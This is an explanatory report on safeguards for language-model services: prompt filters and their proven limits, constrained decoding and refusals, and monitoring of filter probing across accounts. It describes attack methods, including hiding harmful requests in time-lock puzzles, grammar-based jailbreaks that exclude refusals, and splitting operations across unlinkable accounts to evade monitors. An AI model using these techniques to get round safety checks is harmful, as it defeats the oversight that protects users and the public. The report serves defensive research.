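Conversely, a hole in a box may not correspond to any text, because most combinations of internal numbers probably never occur in practice. Kezins and colleagues could not convert a failing point back into words, which makes the failures hard for an attacker to exploit and for a developer to fix. They built the regions entirely from toxic examples, so the results do not cover filters for biological or chemical weapons.

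### A puzzle that a fast filter cannot solve

Certificates are meant to prove that a particular filter works. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter that uses little computation can work. The main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until the recipient has done a set amount of computation.

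The classic time-lock puzzle uses repeated squaring. In a small example, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 at each step. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. The puzzle's maker, however, knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A theorem from number theory lets the maker replace this exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16.

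Nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to factor a number with hundreds of digits. Someone who knows the factors of such a number can use it to quickly make a puzzle that takes everyone else millions of squarings to solve. Ball and colleagues use the solution as a key to hide a harmful request inside an ordinary-looking prompt, and they construct a model that solves the puzzle and follows the request. A filter much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can hardly distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

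The proof assumes that repeated squaring has no general shortcut. Decades of experience support this assumption, but nobody has proved it. A large quantum computer would break the puzzle. Newer puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues have not yet extended their main theorem to cover these.

They also prove related results under other conditions. In the table, a one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. An efficient filter is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In theory, this definition includes filters slower than the model.

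| What the filter does | Assumption | Filters that fail | Special condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the prompt | Repeated squaring has no shortcut | Those much faster than the model | The model solves hidden puzzles |
| Checks the prompt | One-way functions exist | All efficient ones | The model and attacker share a secret key |
| Checks the prompt | Public-key encryption exists | All efficient ones | The model decrypts messages sent with its public key |
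| Checks the answer | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient ones | The harm is itself hard to recognise |
| Rewrites the prompt | Some hidden watermarks survive the rewriting | Efficient ones limited to those edits | The model reads the hidden message |

### What the result leaves possible

The main theorem shows that no general method can produce a reliable, low-compute prompt filter for every possible model without looking inside the model. It does not prove that every real filter fails. For any given model, Ball and colleagues construct a modified version that searches prompts for puzzles and already has a list of the harmful requests it might find. They admit that this behaviour is contrived, but argue that weaknesses which once looked artificial have later caused real losses, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network.

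Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying to any filter-based system, which is broader than the theorem. The article also describes a similar practical experiment, in which researchers hid requests in a puzzle much simpler than the theorem's. The models behind several commercial chatbots could solve it, but their filters could not. This supports the view that a gap in ability between filter and model is a real weakness. However, a developer can train a filter to recognise a simple puzzle, so the experiment does not show that the gap must remain. The theorem's puzzles defeat any filter fast enough for the theorem to apply.

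The theorem does not cover every filter that uses less computation than the model it protects. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) set the model's running time at t and the filter's at t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were 1/2 and the model took a million steps, the theorem would cover filters that take up to about a thousand steps, ignoring constant factors. It would not cover a guard model that uses a tenth of the protected model's computation, which is 100,000 steps. The theorem doesn't give a value of ε for real systems, so nobody can use it to calculate how large a filter should be.

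The theorem also does not apply to filters that read the protected model's internal state, as Anthropic's linear probe does. If the model has to decode a hidden request before answering it, some trace of the decoded request may appear in its activations. The theorem does not rule out that a probe could find this trace, but it does not show that one would.

Filters can also check the model's answer. Ball and colleagues note that an answer filter is easy to build when the harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem about answers concerns harm that nobody can identify efficiently, such as a subtle flaw in a long business plan. A filter could therefore still catch a plainly written dangerous recipe even if the request for it was perfectly hidden.

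The most direct fix is to make the filter as capable as the model, but the company would then need a reason to trust the filter more than the model.

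## What constrained decoding guarantees and what it does not

Constrained decoding can also give a developer a guarantee, without a filter having to judge what a text means. It stops a language model from writing any token that would break a formal rule. Companies use it mainly to produce output that other software can read. A shop's ordering program, for example, needs a product code and a quantity in fixed places, and would fail if a sentence came before them. The same method can restrict a model to harmless actions or force it to refuse. But if the rule excludes every wording of a refusal, the model can't refuse.

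### From a rule to a mask

The rule is called a grammar, and it describes every permitted output. It can be a short list of words, a pattern for dates or the full syntax of a programming language. A second program, the checker, keeps track of what the model has written and works out which tokens may come next. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, describe the procedure, which repeats for every token:

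1. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. The checker tries each token at the end of the text so far. It marks the token 1 if the result could still become a permitted output, and 0 if not. These marks form the mask.
3. The software sets the probability of every token marked 0 to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and draws the next token from them.

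If pᵢ is the model's probability for token i and mᵢ is the token's mark, the new probability is

qᵢ = mᵢpᵢ / (m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + …)

With the earlier vocabulary {c, a, t, s, ca, at, ts, cat, cats} and a grammar that permits only *cat* and *cats*, the tokens c, ca, cat and cats get a 1 at the start and the other five get a 0. If the model picks ca, only t and ts remain. After cat, the model can add s or stop.

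This checker only has to track how far the model has got, so it can be a finite-state machine, a program with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) credits Willard and Louf with compiling text patterns into such machines in 2023. Nested brackets need more memory, because the checker has to track which ones are still open. Dong and colleagues therefore use pushdown automata, which add a stack to the machine to record the open brackets.

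### A grammar without a refusal

Suppose someone asks a library's assistant to lend a reference book that must stay in the building. For simplicity, each possible answer is a single token.

| Answer | Model's own probability | Grammar without a refusal | Grammar with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Lend for a day | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Lend for a week | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

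Without the refusal, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.30. Dividing each by this sum gives 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 and 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33. The assistant is now certain to produce output in the right form and to lend the book. The library's software receives a valid loan, with no sign that the model would probably have declined without the constraint.

The software could record the probability it discarded, 0.70 in this case, and send such cases to a person for review. This warning would be noisy, because a model may also put most of its probability on a harmless opening, such as "Certainly", that the grammar excludes.

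### Rules about letters and choices about tokens

Most grammars are rules about characters, but a model generates tokens. If a developer tries to ban the word *cats* by excluding the token cats, the model can still write it as ca + ts, or with any of the five other tokenisations. To ban the word, the checker has to track the letters in the output, regardless of which tokens spell them.

A token can also span more than one part of a grammar. JSON, a common data format, stores information in labelled fields, as in `{"pet":"cat"}`. A vocabulary may contain a single token for the three characters `":"`, which close the label, separate it from the value and open the value. A checker that handles one part at a time would exclude this token even though the text is legal. The model would then have to generate the characters as separate tokens, in a non-canonical sequence that was rare in its training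 data.

Even a correct checker can distort the model's choices, because it renormalises one token at a time. Suppose a grammar permits only *red rose* and *blue bell*. The model starts with *red* 90% of the time and *blue* 10%. After *red*, it gives *rose* a probability of only 1%, since it nearly always continues with a word that the grammar excludes. After *blue*, it gives *bell* 90%. The model's own probabilities for the two phrases are

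- **red rose:** 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009
- **blue bell:** 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

Without the constraint, the model is ten times as likely to write *blue bell* as *red rose*. Under the constraint, however, both first words can lead to a permitted phrase, so *red* keeps its 90% probability. *Rose* is then the only permitted next word, so the model writes *red rose* nine times out of ten.

Effects like this may help explain why valid output is sometimes less accurate. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of how well models extract data from documents, found that accuracy can fall when a provider enforces a complex schema (a description of the fields a JSON output must have). The order of the fields may also affect refusals. If the option to decline is in the last field, the model has to write all the others before it can decline.

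### What the guarantee covers

If the grammar describes the right set of outputs and the checker works correctly, every finished output belongs to that set. The wording of the prompt cannot change this, because the mask acts after the model calculates its probabilities. A classifier does not guarantee that the text it lets through belongs to the intended set.

Constrained decoding guarantees that the output matches the schema only if the output is finished and the software supports every rule in the schema. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, warns that a response may not match the schema if the model refuses or reaches its length limit. According to *ExtractBench*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of the JSON Schema standard. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* summarises a study in which Geng and colleagues tested six constrained-decoding programs on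 ten thousand real schemas and found that support varied substantially. A developer who relies on a particular limit, such as at most ten items per order, should therefore also use ordinary code to check that the output respects it.

### Secure code and correct code

Researchers have tried to write grammars and similar constraints that capture part of a program's meaning as well as its form. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) wanted to reduce security faults in programs written by language models. An earlier study had found faults in 40% of the programs that GitHub's Copilot generated. Fu and colleagues built a benchmark of 91 programming tasks covering 34 kinds of weakness and wrote security constraints by hand, each a keyword or short template that the program had to contain. One template checked that a list position existed before the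 program used it.

They also changed how researchers measure success. A program that does nothing has few security faults, so a score for security alone can reward useless code. After training to avoid security faults, a small model called CodeGen scored 71.91% on an older measure that ignored correctness, but only 29.14% of its programs were both secure and correct.

The specially trained model reached 36.3% with a better way of choosing tokens, while constrained decoding on the original CodeGen reached 51.25% without any extra training. Constrained decoding also improved all six open models in the comparison, and with it each did better than an unconstrained GPT-4. All these models are now old, so the ranking is only of historical interest. The method is limited because a required check does not make the rest of a program secure or correct, and nearly half of CodeGen's programs still failed.

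Maninger and colleagues reported a similar pattern in July 2026 for code that calls online services such as calendars. They automatically translated each service's technical documentation into constraints, which eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments. On their main set of 395 tasks, the number of correct calls roughly tripled on average when the model wrote the whole call, and more than doubled when it only filled in the arguments. But the constraints didn't guarantee a correct call. A request to book the dentist on Tuesday can still produce a legal calendar entry for Thursday.

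### Closed lists and free text

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a model's output, and it can also rule out harmful outputs if someone has checked every output it permits. Suppose a model controls a greenhouse by choosing one of five actions, such as opening a vent, and one of ten durations. A person can check all 50 possible outputs in an afternoon, and an attacker's input cannot make the model produce any others.

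The attacker can still influence which of the 50 actions the model chooses. Closing the vents is harmless on a cool evening but may kill the plants on a hot day. A developer has to consider when each action is safe and what happens if the model repeats it. Ordinary software can enforce some limits, for example by blocking commands to close the vents when the temperature is above a threshold.

Checking every output becomes impossible once the grammar includes a free-text field. A field of 20 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 allows 10⁸⁰ combinations. The grammar guarantees that the field contains text, but that text can be a recipe, a lie or an instruction to another program. A developer could exclude certain words but could not exclude every way of paraphrasing them.

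*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this gap with models that take orders, comparing a software-enforced schema with prompt instructions alone.

| Model | Correct orders, prompt only | Correct orders, schema | Unsafe orders accepted, prompt only | Unsafe orders accepted, schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.0% | 81.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.3% | 30.7% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
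| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | 36.0% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 45.0% | 41.7% |

The two smallest models accepted fewer unsafe orders with the schema, a drop larger than chance would explain. The schema made no clear difference for the other two. The choice of model mattered far more, since under the schema the best model accepted no unsafe orders and the worst accepted over 40% of them.

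### Forcing a refusal

A mask can also leave a refusal as the only permitted output. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to support a guard model that normally gives advice instead of blocking. The guard labels each request as harmful or harmless and writes a short explanation. If it labels the request harmful, the software puts the explanation in front of the request before the main model answers. The main model can then give a careful answer to a borderline question that a filter would have refused, but it might not follow the advice.

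Their theorem, published in April 2026, deals with that danger by adding a constraint. Whenever the guard labels a request harmful, the mask permits only a fixed refusal. The system then produces the same results as an ordinary filter that uses the same guard. The proof has two cases. If the label is "harmless", both systems pass the request to the same model. If the label is "harmful", both refuse with certainty. For every request x, therefore,

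R_advisor(x) = R_filter(x)

where R is the expected harm of the answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

The theorem does not rule out mistakes by the guard. If the guard misses 2% of harmful requests, then out of 1,000 such requests the system refuses 980 and passes 20 to the main model without a warning, though the main model may refuse some of them.

Huang and colleagues' guard correctly labelled and explained 85.95% of harmful test requests and 95.08% of harmless ones. With forced refusals, up to 14% of the harmful requests would pass and up to 5% of the harmless ones would be refused. Forcing refusals also gives up the careful answers that were the reason for using an advisor.

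If the software doesn't force a refusal, a weaker result applies:

R_advisor(x) ≤ R_filter(x) + β

Here β is the highest probability that the main model gives an unsafe answer despite the warning. If the guard misses 20 of 1,000 unsafe requests (2%) and β is 3%, the main model would give unsafe answers to up to 29 of the 980 flagged requests. The 20 missed requests could cause further harm.

A developer can estimate β from a test, but small tests give loose limits. Even if a model heeded the warning on all of 1,000 flagged requests, a developer using Huang and colleagues' formula could conclude with 95% confidence only that the average failure rate was below 4.3%. The rate could be much higher on requests that an attacker chooses carefully.

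They also suggest that it is enough to force one key word of the refusal and then let the model write freely. This does not follow from the theorem, which requires the whole output to be the fixed refusal. A reply forced to begin with "Sorry" can still answer the question.

### Leaving room for a refusal

In the cases so far, the defender writes the grammar, but some services let users supply their own. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) reports that user-supplied schemas can weaken a model's refusals. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, June 2026) reports the same for code grammars.

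The simplest remedy is to include a way to refuse in every grammar. In the library example, this restores the 70% chance that the assistant declines. The service should add this option itself, since a user who writes the whole grammar could leave it out. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a separate refusal value that the model can return instead of output matching the schema, and that the developer's software can detect automatically. Honest developers then have to write code to handle refusals, but they also avoid mistaking a refusal for data.

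A study without token masks provides some evidence that an explicit refusal option helps. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models multiple-choice questions in which every option was harmful. The models could refuse in their own words, but many that had refused the same question in open form chose or justified an option. On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 31%, while GPT-5's stayed below 2%. Adding a refusal to the options brought the rate close to zero for several of the more capable models, although the benefit varied.

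A refusal option is useful only if the model still recognises the request as harmful. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that describing an agent's tools in schema format weakened the internal signals linked to refusal. It proposes a preliminary step called SafeKeep, in which the model reads the same tool descriptions as plain text and answers only whether the request would be unsafe to carry out. If the answer is no, the request goes to the normal agent with its original schemas, and if it is yes, the software blocks the tools and directs the model to refuse. The extra step takes time, and its reliability depends on the model's judgement.

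### Checking the schema and the finished output

A service that filters only the prompt never examines a schema that the user sends with it. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* proposes, without measured results, auditing schemas directly and flagging those that look unusual or don't fit the prompt. It also warns that auditing every schema together with its prompt would take a lot of computation in long conversations and might be too hard for small guard models. A company could reduce the work by approving common schemas once and examining only new ones, but people who build unusual software would then wait longer or face more false alarms.

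The service can also check the complete output before anything acts on it. Software usually can't use half a JSON object, so waiting for the end is less inconvenient here than in a chat. *When JSON Is Not Enough* recommends checking each order against the shop's catalogue and safety policy after it has passed the schema. If the order fails a check, or the check itself breaks down, the software should ask the customer to clarify safety-critical details instead of guessing a correction.

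*Preventing Another Tessa* (2025) describes a design for health-related assistants with a similarly strict rule. A language model judges the draft while simple scanners search for forbidden phrases and numbers. The software releases the text only if every check returns "safe", and an uncertain verdict leads to a standard refusal or a human reviewer. The judge should preferably come from a different model family than the model that wrote the draft, so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Requiring every check to agree raises the number of false alarms.

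Agents need another check between reading a valid output and carrying it out. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends a separate authorisation step here, so that a well-formed instruction does not automatically gain access to a tool. In the greenhouse, software might let the model adjust a vent on its own but require a person to approve a complete shutdown.

*When Grammar Guides the Attack* points out that a harmful response can have the same structure as a record from legitimate safety testing. An output checker that uses only the finished text must therefore either block some honest research or let some harmful answers through. Telling the two apart would require knowing who sent the request and why, and the sender can lie about the purpose.

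### Safety training under a grammar

Ordinary safety training mostly teaches a model to decline in sentences, which a grammar for program code may exclude. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to have a second safe response. Their method, CodeShield, teaches an order of preference:

refusal in words > harmless code > harmful code

The model should refuse if the grammar allows sentences, and write a harmless, unrelated program if it allows only code. CodeShield pairs each of 2,000 harmful training requests with five programs drawn at random from a large public collection. If it used a single standard program, someone could write a grammar that excludes it. A grammar that excluded all programs like those in the collection would also exclude much of the structure that a harmful program needs.

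The training also included 40,000 ordinary programming tasks to preserve the model's skills. Zhang and colleagues compared CodeShield with safety training that taught the model to refuse only in words. The table shows the average attack success rate on two collections of harmful coding requests, 502 in all.

| Model and setting | Original model | Training on refusals in words | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
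| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, no grammar | 28.4% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, code grammar | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no grammar | 71.9% | 34.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code grammar | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B, no grammar | 54.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B, code grammar | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

Without a grammar, training the models to refuse in words worked well for two of the three, but much of the benefit disappeared when the grammar allowed only code. With the grammar, CodeShield brought the rate below 8% for all three models. Qwen2.5-7B produced fewer harmful programs with the grammar than without it.

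The effect on honest programmers varied by model. On two standard sets of programming problems, the average share solved at the first attempt fell from 68.6% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder and rose from 49.3% to 51.5% for Qwen2.5. It fell furthest for LLaMA3, from 53.7% to 46.9%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knew about CodeShield and could revise the grammar up to ten times per request. The success rate stayed between 4.4% and 12.6%, but it rose in four of the six combinations of model and collection. For Qwen2.5-7B on one collection, it rose from 3.3% to 8.6%. The test probably understates the danger because it counted only the response from the last round, while a real attacker would keep a success from any round.

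Small differences in these figures mean little because another language model judged the responses, and in a check of 100 responses its judgements matched people's 87% of the time. The three trained models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models behind commercial services.

When a model trained with CodeShield mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, the user receives a working but irrelevant program with no explanation, and automated software might run it. A visible refusal is better wherever the service can provide one. Returning harmless code makes more sense as a last resort, for open models or for grammars that the developer can't control.

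### Who controls the grammar

When the defender writes the grammar, nothing an attacker types can change the mask. If the grammar contains only a closed list of actions, even an expert must either find a fault in the checker or the software that carries out the actions, or get the model to choose a permitted action at the wrong moment. If the grammar has a free-text field, the attacker can try to get a harmful answer there, but must get past the same refusals and filters as in an ordinary chat. A forced refusal protects only against requests that the guard model recognises, so an expert could search for one it misses, as the UK institute did with two deployed filters.

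A grammar offers no protection when the user writes it, so safety depends on the other defences. On the user's own machine, the only other defence is the model's safety training, which further training can remove. A hosted service can add checks on the request, the schema and the finished output. It can also accept only grammars that its own staff have tested, but this would shut out customers whose software needs a format that nobody anticipated.

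## Detecting the probing across many queries

Filters and grammars handle each request separately, so they treat a user's thousandth variation of a blocked request like a first attempt, although a service that keeps records could easily tell the difference. Batch-level monitoring, which Davies and colleagues recommend, looks for patterns of misuse across many queries or accounts. How much it helps depends mainly on whether the company can link queries from the same attacker.

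### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Research on this idea began with image classifiers. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) builds on the observation that attacks based on repeated queries send long runs of very similar images. The search for a hidden threshold described earlier also sends very similar queries. Its tenth number, 0.6377, was within 0.001 of two earlier ones, whereas ten numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 are typically about 0.1 apart.

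Their detector is called stateful because it keeps information from one query to the next. It handles each new image in four steps:

1. A neural network converts the image into 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar numbers to an image and to a rotated, shifted or brightened copy.
2. The software compares these numbers with those of the same user's earlier images and averages the 50 smallest distances.
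3. If the average falls below a threshold, the software treats the query as part of an attack.
4. The service closes the account, so the attacker has to open another.

The detector made attacks more expensive but did not prevent them. The Boundary Attack still found an altered image every time, after about 14,700 queries, but it set off the detector 288 times on average and would have used up as many accounts. Chen and colleagues also adapted attacks to their own defence, and the best of these succeeded 76% of the time, with 97 detections per altered image. They estimated that an attacker who wanted to stay undetected on a single account would pay about $1,500 per altered image, compared with $20 without the defence.

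They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would raise an alarm, but assumed that users send images in random order. A shop that submits photos of the same shoe from ten angles would look much more suspicious. Text has the same problem, because a company's software may send one instruction thousands of times a day and change only the customer's name. Similarity between queries is therefore weak evidence of an attack unless something else, such as a series of blocked queries, supports it.

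### Why the early detectors failed

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) attacked four stateful detectors, including the original one. Its adaptive attacks succeeded almost every time against all four, although earlier attacks had never beaten the strongest of them. Each rejected query or closed account revealed something about how similar queries had to be to trigger the detector, just as a filter's answers reveal something about the filter.

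Chen and colleagues foresaw this leak. They suggested delaying each ban so that the attacker could not tell which query had caused it. They also expected that anyone exploiting the leak would still need thousands of accounts. Feng and colleagues regard new accounts as nearly free. If that is right, a detector that only checks each account's queries separately gives little protection.

Two of the four detectors avoided this problem by comparing each query with those of all users, which lets them detect similar queries sent from different accounts. But they can also match queries from unrelated users who upload the same popular picture, so they reject the query instead of closing the account.

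Every threshold involves a trade-off between catching attacks and sparing honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on detection for a broad class of these systems. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a newer image detector and reports that the attack by Feng and colleagues can beat it only by adding a lot of visible noise. That is encouraging, but the result comes from the detector's own developers, and developers have a poor record of testing their own defences.

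### Counting blocked requests

For a language model's filter, the simplest warning sign is the number of requests it blocks from one user. Suppose a user sends 200 harmless requests a day and the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of them. The user can expect 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 blocks a day. If the errors are independent, the Poisson formula, a standard approximation for rare events, gives the probability of exactly k blocks:

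P(k) = e^(−0.2) · 0.2^k / k!

The table applies it to ten million such users.

| Wrongful blocks in a day | Probability | Users out of ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.9% | 8,187,000 |
| 1 | 16.4% | 1,637,000 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 164,000 |
| 3 | 0.11% | 10,900 |
| 4 | 0.0055% | 546 |
| 5 or more | 0.00023% | 23 |

The probability of five or more blocks is about 0.0000023, so a rule that flags users at five blocks would raise 23 false alarms a day, which a small team could review. Flagging users at three blocks would raise about 11,500 a day.

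The difference matters because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 users are probing the filter and each is blocked at least five times a day. With the limit at five, 100 of the 123 flagged users are attackers. Lowering the limit to three would make attackers less than 1% of flagged users, so reviewers would spend nearly all their time on honest people.

Counting blocks also forces an attacker to slow down. If the filter blocks half of an attacker's queries, they can send only about eight a day without reaching five blocks. At that pace, the UK institute's search against Claude's filter would have taken more than 200 years on one account, but less than three months on 1,000 accounts. Counting blocks therefore stops an impatient amateur with one account, but an organised group with many accounts can get round it.

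OpenAI's developer page *Safety checks* describes a similar rule for GPT-5 and later models. When an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

If an organisation runs an app with thousands of users, one person's behaviour could get everyone cut off. OpenAI therefore recommends that the organisation attach a coded label to each user's requests, so that OpenAI can block only the person responsible. The labels are optional, and OpenAI relies on the organisation to stop blocked people from opening new accounts.

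### When false alarms come in clusters

The figure of 23 false alarms assumes that errors are independent, but real errors are not. For example, a biologist's honest work on bacteria may resemble the misuse that the filter is meant to catch. If the filter wrongly blocks 2% of her requests, she can expect four blocks a day. By the Poisson formula, she then has a 37% chance of reaching the limit of five on any given day, and a 90% chance of reaching it at least once in a five-day working week.

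With 10,000 such biologists among the ten million users, the rule would raise about 3,700 false alarms a day instead of 23, yet the filter's average error rate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.102%. A company that checked only the average would not notice that it was about to ban many of these biologists.

People also trigger repeated blocks by trying again. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, an unverified complaint on OpenAI's forum, a researcher says that a block interrupted a task meant to run overnight, and that asking for whatever part of the answer was allowed produced the same warning. A rule that counts blocks would record two for one misunderstanding. An honest user who rewords a question until it passes can look much like somebody probing the filter, at least for the first few attempts.

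Human review before a ban would catch many of these mistakes. A high daily limit on blocked queries would also spare nearly all honest users, since a biologist might have five a day while an automated search has thousands. The limit would still catch the crudest searches, but a patient attacker could stay below it.

### Looking for one operation in many accounts

Attackers also spread their work over several accounts to disguise its purpose, not just to keep each account's query count low. In 2025, attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations. They split the operation into tasks that looked like ordinary defensive work, and Anthropic uncovered it by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) recounts this case and describes a monitor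 that connects such evidence automatically while an attack is under way.

An ordinary monitor first scores each conversation for suspicion. The software then groups the conversation with similar ones from other accounts and adds up the highest scores in the group. If the alarm threshold for a single conversation is 0.7, three related ones scoring 0.4 each would pass individually, but their sum of 1.2 may be enough to prompt a closer look. A language model then reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether they belong to one operation. About 99% of traffic passes with almost no extra delay.

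The researchers hid simulated attacks in 10 or 100 times as much harmless traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it.

| Harmless traffic | What the monitor reads | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | One conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Related conversations | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | One conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
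| 100 times | Related conversations | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Reading related conversations together clearly helped, but the false-alarm rate of 1.47% is too high for a large service. With ten million harmless conversations a day, that rate would mean 147,000 refusals, and attacks would be much rarer than in the simulation. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

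Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, knowing fully how it worked. They found that an operation could escape notice for longer when its parts were worded so differently that the software put them in separate groups. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to do, because people reuse variations of one attack even after changing accounts. This is the closest published evidence on filter probing, which also produces many variations of one input. The researchers did not test the monitor on an automated search like the UK institute's.

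### Accounts that nobody can link

Even with better software, grouping queries by similarity cannot always show whether one person is behind several accounts. Suppose one account asks how to make pastry, a second how to cook apples and a third how hot an oven should be. One person may be putting together an apple pie, or three strangers may each want one answer. The company's records are the same in both cases, so any rule based on them will treat the cases alike.

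*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this observation for harmful tasks that can be split into individually acceptable requests and sent through accounts the service cannot link. If attackers can retry after a block, no monitor can keep both the attackers' success rate and the number of wrongly refused requests low.

They also tested ten policies on 91 tasks, with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of information. To count as usable, a policy could refuse at most 1% of these. None of the ten stopped the attacks within the limits. One policy, which had been given an exact list of which request supplied which piece, could stop every attack only by refusing about 22% of the harmless requests. The tasks and traffic were artificial, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

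Probing a filter is easier to notice than a divided task, because probing produces blocks, while every piece of a divided task may pass. The proof therefore does not show that monitoring must miss a search for a filter's boundary. But a company still has to link the blocks to the same search. If 1,000 unconnected accounts each receive four blocks a day, each account looks like an honest user who was blocked by mistake.

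Sun and colleagues conclude that the defender needs more than the text of the requests, such as reliable evidence that two accounts belong together, a cost for each new identity, or proof that a user is authorised to do the work.

### Identity checks and trusted access

Identity checks make new accounts harder to get. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* that OpenAI planned to require a government-issued identity document from organisations that wanted to use some of its future models. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so anyone who wanted 1,000 verified organisations within that period would need 1,000 documents.

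This check would stop most amateurs and make bans more effective, since a banned person could not return with just a new email address. A criminal group with stolen documents, or a government that can issue its own, would only lose time and money. The check also excludes honest people from countries whose documents OpenAI does not accept.

Trusted access deals with the biologist's problem. A company checks who a user is and what they work on, then gives approved users a less restricted service. OpenAI has such a programme for the life sciences. For computer security, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes approvals that cover only a particular person or service, project and model, with separate approval for the more specialised models.

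If most legitimate specialists have approval, the filter can be stricter with everyone else while disrupting less honest work. Deciding whom to approve then becomes the difficulty, because a researcher at a well-known university can easily document their work, while an independent researcher or a student may not be able to. An attacker who steals an approved account gets a less restricted model, so the company still has to monitor approved users.

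### What the companies report

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition gives 1.45 million for the second half, and the July 2026 edition gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. These figures include bans for every reason, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one reason, along with repeated violations of the usage policy. The roughly eightfold increase in the first half of 2026 therefore does not show that eight times as many people misused Claude, or that Anthropic became better at catching them.

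In the first half of 2026, banned users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11%. In the second half of 2024, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), it overturned 1,500 bans after 36,000 appeals, or about 4%. Neither percentage is the rate of wrongful bans, because most banned users never appeal and those who do are probably more likely to be innocent. Still, the 42,000 reversals mean that many people lost access by mistake, at least for a while.

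Both companies also publish threat reports on operations they have detected and stopped. The 2025 espionage case comes from one of them. These reports show that monitoring catches some capable attackers, and they help other companies recognise the same methods. They cannot show how many attackers went unnoticed, and none of these documents gives a detection rate. The only measured rates come from experiments such as those by Brown and colleagues.

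OpenAI's pages describe gentler measures than a ban. The company may hold back an answer while it runs a further check, and *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a notice of this check does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. OpenAI admits that the systems for its security models may flag legitimate research, and a user who loses access can ask support to restore it before the usual seven days are over. But when OpenAI is highly confident of a violation and blocks an individual user's label, it currently cannot unblock that label.

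### Stored records and delayed action

A company can only look for patterns in what it has kept, so monitoring conflicts with privacy. Chen and colleagues reduced the conflict by storing the 256 numbers for each image instead of the image itself. Storing them cost at most 14 cents a month, even for the heaviest user. For text, such numbers still contain information about what the user wrote, and a reviewer who has only the numbers can't check whether an alarm was false.

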